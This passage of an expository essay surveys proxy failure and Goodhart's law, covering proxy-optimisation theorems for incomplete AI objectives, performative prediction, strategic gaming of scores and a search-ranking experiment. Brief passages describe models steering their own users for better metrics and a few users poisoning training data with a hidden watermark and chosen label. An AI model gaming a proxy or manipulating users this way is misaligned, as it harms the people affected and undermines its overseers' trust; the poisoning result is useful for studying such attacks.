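Haig's own commentary on the article describes a less hostile arrangement. Administrators judge academics by their students' evaluations, which depend partly on the grades the academics give. Teachers and students therefore collude, exchanging good grades for good evaluations. This devalues the grades, and each proxy makes the other less reliable. Clear criteria make it easier for students to game an assessment, but they also make it harder for the assessor to be corrupt, so Haig doesn't conclude that universities should simply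 trust people's judgement.

Braganza thinks that regulators should nearly always combine several proxies for different aspects of the goal, but he warns that checking them takes time and money. His father, who worked in a hospital for many years, was dismayed to see staffing shift from medicine towards administration. If hospitals hired those administrators to keep the metrics accurate, the metrics have changed the regulator as well as the doctors. One man's recollection is weak evidence for that, and hospitals have other reasons to hire administrators.

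### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Proxy failure" covers several different processes, and only some of them change anything in the world. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. Suppose that an energy company wants to build turbines where the wind is strong:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The company measures the wind at fifty sites for a year and picks the highest figure, which probably belongs to a windy site that also had a lucky year.
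- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. If the company builds enough turbines in one area, they slow the wind that made the area attractive.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims interferes. A landowner who wants the rent might cut down the trees around the gauge, or measure several fields and send in only the best figure.

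The regressional kind is unavoidable with an imperfect measure. If half the variance between the sites' yearly figures is luck, a site that measured 2 metres per second above the average will typically turn out to be only about 1 above it. For the same reason, the monetary aggregate that had been steadiest was likely to be less steady after the central bank chose it.

The regressional and extremal kinds can arise from selection alone. The company can choose a disappointing site, or misjudge a stormy one, without altering the wind. The causal kind requires an intervention in the world, and it can occur even if the company understands the wind perfectly. The adversarial kind may or may not change the world, since cutting down trees changes the landscape but sending in the best of several figures changes only what the company sees.

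Selection can still reshape the world. It determines which hill has turbines on it and who gets into a law school or a job centre. Repeated selection can also change the options themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution, in which each generation comes from the survivors of the last. Markets can work this way too, as when the banks' demand for risky debts with high credit ratings encouraged lenders to make more of them.

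### Effort moves to the measured task

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of how a proxy redirects work. An employee divides effort between a task whose results the employer can measure and another whose results it can't. The tasks are equally tiring, so how tired the employee gets depends only on the total effort. People will do some work for a fixed salary, if only because they would be bored otherwise, but the salary gives the employee no reason to favour either task, so they may as well divide their effort as the employer asks.

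Now the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, t₁. However small the bonus is, the employee loses some money for each hour spent on the other task, t₂, and so puts all their effort into t₁. If the job is worthless without t₂, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even though the metric measures t₁ perfectly.

Real employees don't usually switch so completely. A teacher paid for test scores may still enjoy answering a curious child's questions. In that case only part of the teacher's effort shifts towards the tests, and a small bonus may be worthwhile. John and colleagues report that in later models, the best reward is consistently weaker when people can distort the proxy. Economists use this to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. But they also tend to treat the survival of a business practice as evidence that it is efficient, so the prevalence of fixed wages is rather weak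 support for the theory.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus tied to a metric changes how an employee divides their time. This reshaping is easy to undo. The employee's preferences stay the same, so they would go back to their old division of time if the bonus were removed. An employee who had undergone value capture might keep to the new one even without the bonus.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

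Holmström and Milgrom's result concerns one employee with two tasks. In 2020 the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a similar result for any number of features. They had in mind AI systems with incomplete objectives, but the mathematics applies to any optimiser. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth sets out their model and examines what it proves.

A state of the world is a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each feature that matters. Feature i can't fall below a lower bound bᵢ. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if it satisfies c(s) ≤ 0, where c is a cost function. The true utility function u depends on all n features, while the proxy û depends on only some of them. All three functions are continuous and increase with each feature they depend on. The optimiser can take any route through feasible states towards one where û is as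 high as possible.

The theorem is that if this process converges, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If the process ended with some missing feature k still above bₖ, reducing that feature slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on k. Those resources could then be used to increase a feature that the proxy does include. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the process couldn't have ended at the first state.

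The proof does not depend on true utility, so a department that maximises its number of publications will sacrifice all originality, regardless of how much it matters.

The proof assumes that reducing a feature missing from the proxy always saves resources, which is often false in practice. A school that cares only about test scores can save money by cancelling breakfast, but hungry children may do worse in the test, which would give the school a reason to keep breakfast even though league tables don't include it. The theorem applies to features that compete with the proxy, and a missing feature that helps to produce the proxy gets some protection.

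### An example with two features

Ending at the lower bound sounds bad, but how bad it is depends on where things started. Neth has an example with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The true value of a state is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources impose the limit

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so that each extra unit of either feature uses up twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has equal amounts of both, about 3.32 each, for a true value of about 6.64.

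Suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is x alone. The optimiser maximises x by reducing y to 0. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25. The true value has fallen if the world began at (3, 3), where it was 6, but risen if the world began at (2, 2), where it was 4. It rises in the second case because the optimiser uses resources that were unused at the start.

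The theorem doesn't specify a route, but it is natural to imagine that the optimiser uses up the spare resources first and reduces y only when it has to. The true value then rises before it falls:

| Starting point | True value at the start | Highest true value on the way | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | about 6.6 | about 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | about 4.25 |

From (2, 2), someone who compared only the beginning and the end would call the proxy a modest success and miss that things had once been much better. Curves that rise and then fall like this also occur in the training of AI systems.

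Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible true value minus the true value reached by optimising the proxy. Here it is about 2.4 regardless of the starting point. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the start minus the true value at the end. It is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2), so optimising the proxy from (2, 2) was better than doing nothing.

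### When optimising a proxy must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition, called compactness, under which optimising a proxy does harm. It concerns the set of all states that satisfy the cost limit and reach a given level of true utility, ignoring the lower bounds. For every such level, the set must include its own boundary and not extend to infinity in any direction. They proved that when this condition holds, true utility will eventually fall below any given level, provided that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

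The first of Neth's two objections is to the proviso. Compactness holds in the example above, but the world that began at (2, 2) still ended up better off, because y could not fall below 0. If y could have fallen to −5, the final true value would have been about −0.7. Compactness therefore implies that optimising the proxy would be harmful if things could get bad enough, and they may not be able to get that bad.

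His second objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the optimiser still goes to the same corner and someone who started at (3, 3) is still worse off, so compactness can't be what makes proxies fail.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

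- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: at least one missing feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, the theorem implies that optimising the proxy can't lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, optimising the proxy eventually leads to a state worse than the present one. Both conditions hold at (3, 3), where a world without any y can be worth at most about 4.25. At (2, 2), only Minimal Balance holds. The conditions also require less precision about value. To use Actual Balance, one needs to know only which states are better than others, not by how much.

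Minimal Balance can fail too. Suppose the true value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, neither feature can be negative, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but is worth twice as much, so the best state is x = 0 and y = 5, which is also the state that maximises the proxy.

Neth's conditions are an improvement, but one of them, Actual Balance, comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. It states that losing a certain feature altogether would leave us worse off than we are now, and the theorem then shows that we will lose it. Whether the condition holds for a particular school or hospital is an empirical question. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, which is more persuasive for a decent school than for a terrible one. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, which may come long after the minister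 who set the target has left office.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimiser can reach the best state by changing the proxy as it goes, always including the features whose changes matter most and least to true utility and holding the others constant. This would require measuring everything, which would leave little need for a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall, which in the example would mean stopping at a value of 6 instead of continuing to 4.25. Somebody would have to notice the fall, which is hard if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

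### What moves in the model and what stays fixed

The optimiser in this model changes the world itself. When y falls from 3 to 0, there is less beauty, however accurate the records are. The theorem therefore supports the claim that optimising a proxy metric can reshape the world.

However, the model's true utility function never changes, so nobody can come to want x for its own sake. Neth argues that proxy failure explains why value capture is often harmful, but the model can't represent the capture itself. The meaning of the proxy is also fixed. A unit of x stays the same thing throughout, whereas a British bank deposit in 1973 was a different product from one in 1970. Neth also leaves out strategic interaction, so nobody in the model has any plans. The residents of Hanoi could appear only as part of the cost of obtaining tails, and a rat farm could appear only if the modeller had listed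 farmed rats among the features. Nor can the model represent applicants who read a ranking and go elsewhere, or traders who make a formula more accurate by using it.

Even so, the model shows that we can't tell how much a metric has reshaped the world from how badly it has failed, though people often confuse the two questions. If we start from (3, 3) and replace the proxy x with the proxy y, the optimiser goes to the opposite corner. True value again ends at about 4.25, so the two proxies fail by the same amount, but one leads to a world with happiness and no beauty, and the other does the reverse. In the case where y was worth twice as much as x, the proxy didn't fail at all, but it still eliminated x.

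## The view that the effect can be modelled, measured and steered

Nobody in Neth's model changes their plans in response to the metric. The economist Oskar Morgenstern saw such responses as the central difficulty in forecasting. In 1928 he argued that statistics and economic theory could never make economic forecasts reliable, because people act on a forecast with enough authority, and their actions change the outcome. If a respected institute predicts a copper shortage, firms may open new mines, and the shortage may never come. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't change the weather.

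In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the research that later grew out of this problem, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note that Morgenstern thought the strength of the effect depended on whether one forecaster had a monopoly or several competed. They add that a prediction can also be self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently.

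In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, gave a mathematical reply to Morgenstern. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(t) be the outcome if somebody publishes the forecast t. The forecast comes true if R(t) = t. Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. R(0) can't be less than 0 and R(1) can't be more than 1, so a graph of R begins on or above the diagonal line where the outcome equals the forecast, ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere.

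This refutes the claim that a public forecast must defeat itself, but a forecaster would still need to know R to find the right t. People's responses may also change abruptly. For example, drivers might use a bridge only when the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, and the bridge might jam whenever they use it. A forecast of 49% would then produce a jam and a forecast of 51% would prevent one, so no single forecast would be right. But if the forecaster picked one of the two at random each day, the forecasts would average 50% and the bridge would jam on about half of the days.

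Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently find random forecasts that match outcomes in this way no matter how people respond to them, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits. The guarantee covers only the accuracy tests the forecaster chose in advance. The forecaster at the bridge would fail a test that distinguished 49% from 51%.

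Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose an event's probability always equals the published forecast. Every forecast is then correct on average, including 50%, which doesn't help predict whether the event will happen. A forecast of 0% or 100% would be just as correct and would remove all the uncertainty. Perdomo criticises participants in the older debate for asking only whether a forecast could match the world it helped to create, and ignoring the forecaster's choice between such worlds.

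### Prediction when the population depends on the model

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought this problem into machine learning under the name "performative prediction". They dropped the usual assumption that a model has no effect on the population it describes, but kept nearly everything else about ordinary machine learning.

Write θ for a model's adjustable parameters. The distribution map D gives, for each model that somebody might deploy, the population data D(θ) that would result. Write Risk(θ, Q) for the model's average error, or "loss", on population data Q. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population that its own deployment produces:

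PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Sensitivity measures how strongly the population responds. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the data to turn one population into the other. If ε is 0, the population ignores the model.

There are two ways for a model to be the best one available:

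- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the population that it produced itself.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which means that it wins when we test every model on the population that the model itself would produce.

A company can check whether its model is stable by collecting current data and looking for a better model. If it finds none, the company will see no sign in the data that anything is wrong, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because current data don't show what the population would have looked like under a model that nobody deployed. Campbell faced the same problem when he evaluated social programmes.

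Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each round of retraining reduces the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. Retraining therefore works when the population responds weakly enough.

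### An example with concert tickets

An invented example with one parameter makes these definitions easier to follow. A ticket site publishes a forecast t, between 0 and 1, of the chance that a concert will sell out. People buy more readily when they expect a concert to sell out, so the actual chance is

p = 0.2 + 0.5t

The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't.

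Suppose the site starts with a forecast of 0. 20% of concerts sell out, so the site retrains and forecasts 0.2. Now 30% of concerts sell out, so it forecasts 0.3, then 0.35, and eventually settles at 0.4, the only forecast that matches the resulting sell-out rate. Here ε is 0.5, and γ and β are both 2, so the theorem implies that the distance from 0.4 will at least halve in each round. It halves exactly, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At 0.4, the average loss is 0.24.

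The site could reduce its loss further by publishing a forecast that it knows is too low. The average loss for any forecast t is

p − 2pt + t² = 0.2 + 0.1t

which is lowest when t is 0. If the site always announces 0, it is wrong about every concert that sells out, but it discourages enough buyers that only 20% of them do. The average loss falls to 0.20. An operator that earns money when concerts sell out has no interest in the loss, so it announces 1, and 70% of concerts sell out.

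| What the site wants | Forecast | Concerts that sell out | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast that retraining would leave alone | 0.4 | 40% | 0.24 |
| The lowest average loss | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| The most sold-out concerts | 1 | 70% | 0.30 |

This is a changed-objective comparison, because the site and its customers are the same in every row. In this example, the objective affects how many concerts sell out only because customers respond to the forecast. If they ignored it, p would stay at 0.2 and 20% of concerts would sell out under all three objectives.

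Retraining doesn't always settle. If high forecasts put people off so strongly that p = 1 − t, a site that started at 0 would switch between 0 and 1 forever. A forecast of 0.5 would come true, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's argument guarantees, but retraining would never reach it.

### Learning and steering

If a company's current model is φ, the performative risk of a new model θ has two parts:

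PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss on the current population, which a company reduces by *learning*. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by the population's response. A company reduces this part by *steering*, which means doing better on an objective by changing the population instead of describing it better.

Suppose the ticket site now announces 0.4 and considers announcing 0 instead. On current customers, the new forecast would have a loss of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the present one. But the part in brackets is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, so the total is 0.20. A site that tested the new forecast on past data would therefore reject it, even though announcing it would reduce the loss from 0.24 to 0.20.

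*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) suggests more realistic ways to steer. A video platform could reward channels for making consistent videos, because their audiences are easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos to keep people watching. These are possibilities, not findings about any platform. Developers can create a similar incentive when they train an AI system on the reactions of users the system influences.

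Steering can also be the whole purpose of a prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, discusses American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The districts hope that the help will prove the predictions wrong. Judging the districts only on the accuracy of their predictions would give them a reason to withhold it.

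The basic framework leaves out the effect of past forecasts, so ticket buyers respond to a forecast of 1 in the same way however often the site has misled them. In reality, they would probably stop believing it. In one later version that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, only part of the population responds to a new model in each period, and the rest behaves as before. If a fifth of the ticket market responds in each period and the site switches its forecast from 0.4 to 0, the proportion of concerts that sell out falls to 36%, then to about 33%. The site's average loss doesn't drop below its old value of 0.24 until the eighth period, so a shorter trial would have persuaded the site that steering doesn't reduce its loss.

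Other extensions allow several models to act on the same population, as when universities each use their own model to choose students. Whether a model is good for one university then depends on what the others deploy, and small changes in their behaviour can cause large changes in the data.

Changes in the categories themselves are harder to model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture Hacking's looping effect, or the performativity of economic theory that MacKenzie studied. A distribution map could show more patients with multiple personality disorder, but not doctors and patients gradually changing what the diagnosis means, because the modeller has to decide beforehand what counts as a case.

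### When people change their data to suit the model

A distribution map describes how a population responds without explaining why. The explanation that researchers use most often is strategic classification, in which people alter their own data to get a better result from a model. Somebody whose original data are x₀ chooses new data x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x₀, x′)

where f is the value to them of the model's decision and c is the cost of the change.

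Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 50 points to get a loan. Everyone between 550 and 600 then raises their score to 600. If the bank wants only the people who would have scored at least 600 anyway, it can move the threshold to 650. It then lends to exactly those people, but the ones who started between 600 and 650 have to make themselves look better than they are, even though they would have qualified honestly under the old threshold.

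Researchers call this cost "social burden". According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a decision-maker who assumes that everybody behaves like these applicants will choose a rule with at least as high a social burden as under a broad range of other assumptions. The standard assumptions are also rather implausible. Under them, everyone knows the model, calculates perfectly and faces the same costs, so an applicant with a score of 549 does nothing while one with 550 makes the greatest effort of all. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote other researchers as saying that people are unlikely to react to a model's exact parameters unless most of them are data scientists.

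The standard version of strategic classification also assumes that people change their data without changing the outcome the classifier is supposed to predict. Loan applicants raise their scores, for example, but become no more likely to repay. Strategic classification therefore can't provide evidence that people respond to scores by gaming them, because it assumes that they do.

### When a score rewards real improvement

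People can also respond to a score by improving what it is meant to measure. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied when a scoring rule encourages this instead of gaming the score. They asked how someone with limited effort would divide it between activities that affect the measures differently.

Suppose that a student has one hour to spend and a teacher can see only a test score and a homework mark:

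| An hour spent on | Test points gained | Homework points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 3 |
| Memorising leaked test answers | 5 | 0 |
| Copying a friend's homework | 0 | 5 |

If the teacher grades only the test, the student does best by memorising the leaked answers, and if the teacher grades only the homework, by copying it. But if both count equally, studying earns 6 points and either kind of cheating earns 5, so the two proxies together encourage learning.

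This doesn't always work. Suppose an hour of studying adds only 2 points to each mark. With equal weights, studying now earns 4 points and cheating still earns 5. Changing the weights doesn't help, because half an hour on each kind of cheating adds 2.5 points to each mark, which beats an hour of studying however the teacher combines them. In general, a scoring rule can encourage an activity only if no other use of the same effort would do better on every measure. When that condition fails, the teacher has to make cheating harder or find a measure that studying improves more.

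Braganza's advice to combine several proxies is therefore sound only if the honest activity does reasonably well on all of them at once.

### How far a firm could move its users

The ticket site can steer only because its customers respond to it. Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to change its users' behaviour its "performative power", and define it as

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

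Here z(u) is a user's present data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. To find P, we work out how much users' data would change on average under each action the firm could take, then take the largest result. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the least value that no action exceeds.) In the concert example, if the ticket site currently announces 0.4 and we measure each concert by its chance of selling out, announcing 1 causes the biggest change, so P is 0.3.

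Hardt and colleagues proved that the benefit of steering, compared with learning from current data, is at most a constant times the firm's performative power, P. A firm with no performative power can only learn, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. In their model of strategic classification, a monopoly has the most power because people will put up with a lot to keep using its service, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none.

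A metric can have more influence than any of the firms that use it. If every bank relies on the same credit score, people will arrange their finances around it, even though a single bank may have no power to change their behaviour. Performative power also measures only what a firm *could* do, so a high value doesn't mean that the firm has steered anybody or that doing so would be harmful.

Users can sometimes steer a firm's model in return. In a result that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present, a fraction α of users agree to put a rare signal in their data, such as a hidden watermark, together with a label that they want the model to learn. If the signal turns up in a proportion ξ of ordinary data, a model that fits the data perfectly will attach their label to new data containing the signal with a probability of at least

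1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If 1% of users take part and the signal appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary cases, this probability is about 99.9%. The calculation shows how few people would be enough, but not how hard it would be to get them to cooperate.

### Moving a search result down the page

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested performative power on a real service. They started from the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring Google's own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. How much this mattered depends on how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a page.

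The researchers couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that altered what people saw. More than 80 people installed it, and between September 2023 and January 2024 it collected data on about 57,000 searches. Each time somebody searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It left some pages unchanged, and on others it swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. The researchers ignored the first four days of each person's data in case people behaved differently just after joining a study.

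On Google, the top result normally received 43% of clicks, but only 24% when it was moved down one place. The researchers report this as a 42% fall in its clicks, though the rounded percentages work out to 44%. It lost more than half of its clicks when it was moved down two places. The largest fall, 66%, came when it was moved down one place on pages that also showed advertisements or shopping boxes, compared with pages where the extension had hidden them and left the top result in place. That figure comes only from searches that would normally have produced a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 clicks.

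Whichever result came first received the most clicks in every arrangement, whereas the order would have made no difference if people had firm preferences and clicked only on what they wanted. A search engine that ranked results by their clicks would therefore tend to keep the order it already had, and the researchers describe all of these rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's usual order wasn't arbitrary, though, since its usual top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did in that position.

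Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that position affected their clicks. The researchers had approached them personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for everybody. The Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in Britain, which gives some reassurance.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, that the site is in the top two results for 70% of those, and that the effect on a second-placed result is a fifth smaller than on the first. Taking the smaller effect for both positions gives

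0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Only the 0.66 comes from the experiment. The first figure is close to one in the Commission's decision, and the other two are assumptions.

This design measures clicks on individual searches, so it can't detect lasting changes in users, such as forming new habits or coming to prefer a shop because they keep seeing it first. The analysis assumes that an altered page has no effect on later searches, and the researchers kept their alterations small partly to make this plausible. The Commission had abandoned an experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. The websites' owners couldn't react to the alterations, because they didn't know that a few dozen people were seeing their sites in a different place. A shop that lost two-fifths of its visitors for a year might rewrite its pages, buy advertisements or close.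 Longer experiments on social media feeds come closer to testing for changes in users.

### How little field evidence there is

Testing one rearrangement of a page gives only one point on a distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built such a map by deploying one model after another and recording how the population changed. A bank that tried this might have to wait years for its customers to adjust their finances to each model. It would still know nothing about the models it hadn't tried, and the process could be expensive or unethical.

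Most experiments in this field therefore use only partly real data. Researchers take existing records, such as loan applications, and add a formula for how the applicants respond to a model, often the one from strategic classification. These experiments can show whether an algorithm copes with a given response, but not whether real applicants respond that way, or at all, because the researchers wrote the response into the data.

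Predictions that affect only the outcome are easier to study. A student's past grades stay the same whatever a model predicts, so researchers need to find out only whether the prediction changed the student's chance of graduating. Even this is difficult if a single model makes every prediction by a fixed rule. Students with the same record then always receive the same prediction, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the record. Adding some randomness to the predictions would solve this. A comparison group whose treatment doesn't depend on the model would also solve it, but such a group is hard to justify if the model might save lives.

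Without some comparison of this kind, a model's accuracy can be badly misleading. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, illustrates this with two types of hospital model. The first predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. If staff follow up the high-risk patients and keep them well, the model will seem to have been wrong. The second predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies, the model will seem to have been right. A hospital that compared the two models only on their measured accuracy would therefore keep the second.

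## The view that reshaping is limited and often exaggerated

Sceptics think that people who write about measures too often assume a measure influenced an outcome without ruling out that it was simply accurate. If a model predicts that a patient will die and the patient does, for example, the prediction may have influenced the doctors, or it may just have been right. Most sceptics accept that measures sometimes change things, but they argue that such changes need favourable conditions, that optimising a metric often does little harm, and that better design can prevent much of the harm that occurs.

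### Theories that never came true

In 2005 the management scholars Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton argued that economics had made people more selfish. They said that organisations adopted incentives and competition because economists assumed people were self-interested, and that employees came to behave as the theory predicted. Felin and Foss (2008), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, reply that economists also made strong assumptions about knowledge, such as that people know all their options and the consequences of each. They argue that people have not become omniscient, even though economics has been very influential. They conclude that a theory changes the world mainly when it is closer to the truth than its rivals. In their view, the Black-Scholes formula moved option prices because it explained the value of options better than any alternative.

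MacKenzie doesn't believe that people can make just any theory true either. Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that MacKenzie calls it a "crude claim" that any option formula would have made itself true if authoritative people had proposed it. MacKenzie disagrees with Felin and Foss about whether the formula described a value that already existed. The lasting change in option prices after 1987 makes it harder to believe that it did.

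Felin and Foss's best evidence comes from research on expectations. In well-known experiments, teachers' beliefs about their pupils affected how well the pupils did. Later work by the psychologist Lee Jussim and others found that such beliefs predict behaviour mostly because they are fairly accurate. The self-fulfilling effect was small and faded as people corrected their mistakes. A strong correlation between teachers' expectations and pupils' achievement is therefore poor evidence that the expectations caused the achievement.

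This finding applies less well to metrics that determine where money and people go. A teacher can revise a low opinion of a pupil after reading a good essay, but new information about a law school that has lost strong applicants because of its rank will tend to confirm the rank. Felin and Foss also discuss a run on a sound bank, where they expect people to correct their beliefs as they learn more, but the bank may have closed by then.

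They make a better point about selection. People choose employers partly by how they like to be paid, so a firm that introduces large bonuses will tend to attract people who like bonuses. Its staff may then seem more interested in money than before, even though nobody's aims have changed. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton reply in *How and why theories matter* (2009) that economics often does meet the conditions under which a theory can change the world.

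*Economics is not always performative* (Brisset, 2016) gives three limits on these effects. Some theories give people no practical landmark to act on, existing institutions can interfere, and following a theory has to produce results that confirm it. Black's monthly sheets provided such a landmark, since a trader could look up a price and act on it. A metric usually provides one too, because it gives everybody a number to raise, so this limit applies more to economic theories than to league tables.

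The philosopher Uskali Mäki raises a different objection in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*. He argues that economics doesn't constitute the economy in the way that saying "I apologise" constitutes an apology, and that calling both "performative" obscures how economics has its effects. He leaves aside whether the sociologists' evidence is sound. MacKenzie and Bamford concede much of his argument when they accept that models work through ordinary causes.

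### Who designed the spectrum auctions

Callon's supporters often cite the American auctions of radio spectrum. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to give licences away after slow administrative hearings. From 1982 it used lotteries, which people could enter just to sell any licence they won. In 1993 Congress told the commission to design an auction, and game theorists advised both the commission and the telecommunications companies. Under the design first used in 1994, companies bid for many separate licences at once over several rounds. It raised billions of dollars, and many people called it a triumph for game theory.

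Santos and Rodrigues (2009), in *Economics as social engineering?*, object that no theory existed for the auction to make true. The game theorists themselves said that no theorem specified the best design, because existing theory mostly ignored how one licence can add to another's value or replace it. The final rules combined pieces of theory with guesswork and laboratory experiments. The outcome also fell short of the theorists' aim that licences go to whoever valued them most, since many buyers defaulted and the industry went through a series of bankruptcies and mergers.

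The economist Edward Nik-Khah studied the FCC's archives and concluded that the companies' interests had clearly played a major role in the auction design. The companies had hired game theorists to lobby for rules that suited them. The philosopher Francesco Guala replied that theory and experiments did help the commission choose this design over its main rival, in which companies could bid for packages of licences. Santos and Rodrigues think that both accounts may be right. Callon answers that several groups of economists were trying to build different worlds, and that each had to settle for part of what it wanted.

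That answer makes Callon's thesis hard to refute, since almost any outcome is a compromise between somebody's plans. But the critics also apply a stricter test than reshaping requires. An auction can change who gets a licence without making any theory true, and this one gave licences to the highest bidders instead of drawing them by lottery. It is less clear how much difference this made, because lottery winners could sell their licences. The same large companies might have ended up with many of them anyway, with the profit going to the winners instead of the government.

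Santos and Rodrigues find a clearer case of missing evidence in Callon's account of Norwegian fishing. After Norway introduced tradable quotas, Callon wrote that fishermen had become the calculating maximisers of economic theory. He offered no evidence of how they reasoned, and seems to have inferred it from the existence of the market. MacKenzie is more careful. He and Millo write, in a passage Santos and Rodrigues quote, that option traders may have priced options as the theory prescribed, but "they never became morally atomistic". They also wrote in their original study that the performativity of economics has limits.

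A weaker version of Callon's thesis holds only that economics plays some part in building a market. Santos and Rodrigues call this trivial, because Callon's definition of economics includes so many professions and devices that any market would qualify. Healy has a similar worry. An options exchange, unlike Halley's Comet, would stop without people, so in one sense people "perform" it whatever economists do.

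MacKenzie's four categories are partly an answer to this. He thinks people often use economics and that its use often makes a difference, but that cases where its use makes a theory truer or less true may be rare and hard to identify. He also thinks option pricing is unusual in having a single, stable version of the theory for people to adopt. That is a large concession to the sceptics about economic theories but a smaller one about metrics, because a ranking can change a law school without making any theory true.

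### When optimising a flawed metric does no harm

The slogan that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target allows no exceptions, but the mathematics does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a metric M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Optimisation can be modelled as selection, in which we keep only the candidates who score above a cut-off and then raise the cut-off. In this model, the effect on the goal depends on how common very large errors in the scores are.

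Under a normal distribution they are rare. Suppose that the goal and the error are independent and normal, and that the goal accounts for three-quarters of the variance in scores. Someone who scores 4 points above average will typically be 3 points above average on the goal, and someone who scores 8 above will typically be 6 above. The chosen candidates therefore keep getting better as the cut-off rises. Among the very top scorers, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, because their scores are so close together that the differences reveal little about who is better, but it shrinks slowly.

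The result is different when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In an invented example of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, candidates' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every error is at least 0.1, and above that the probability density of an error x is proportional to x^(−3.5). The correlation between score and quality across all candidates is high, at about 0.89.

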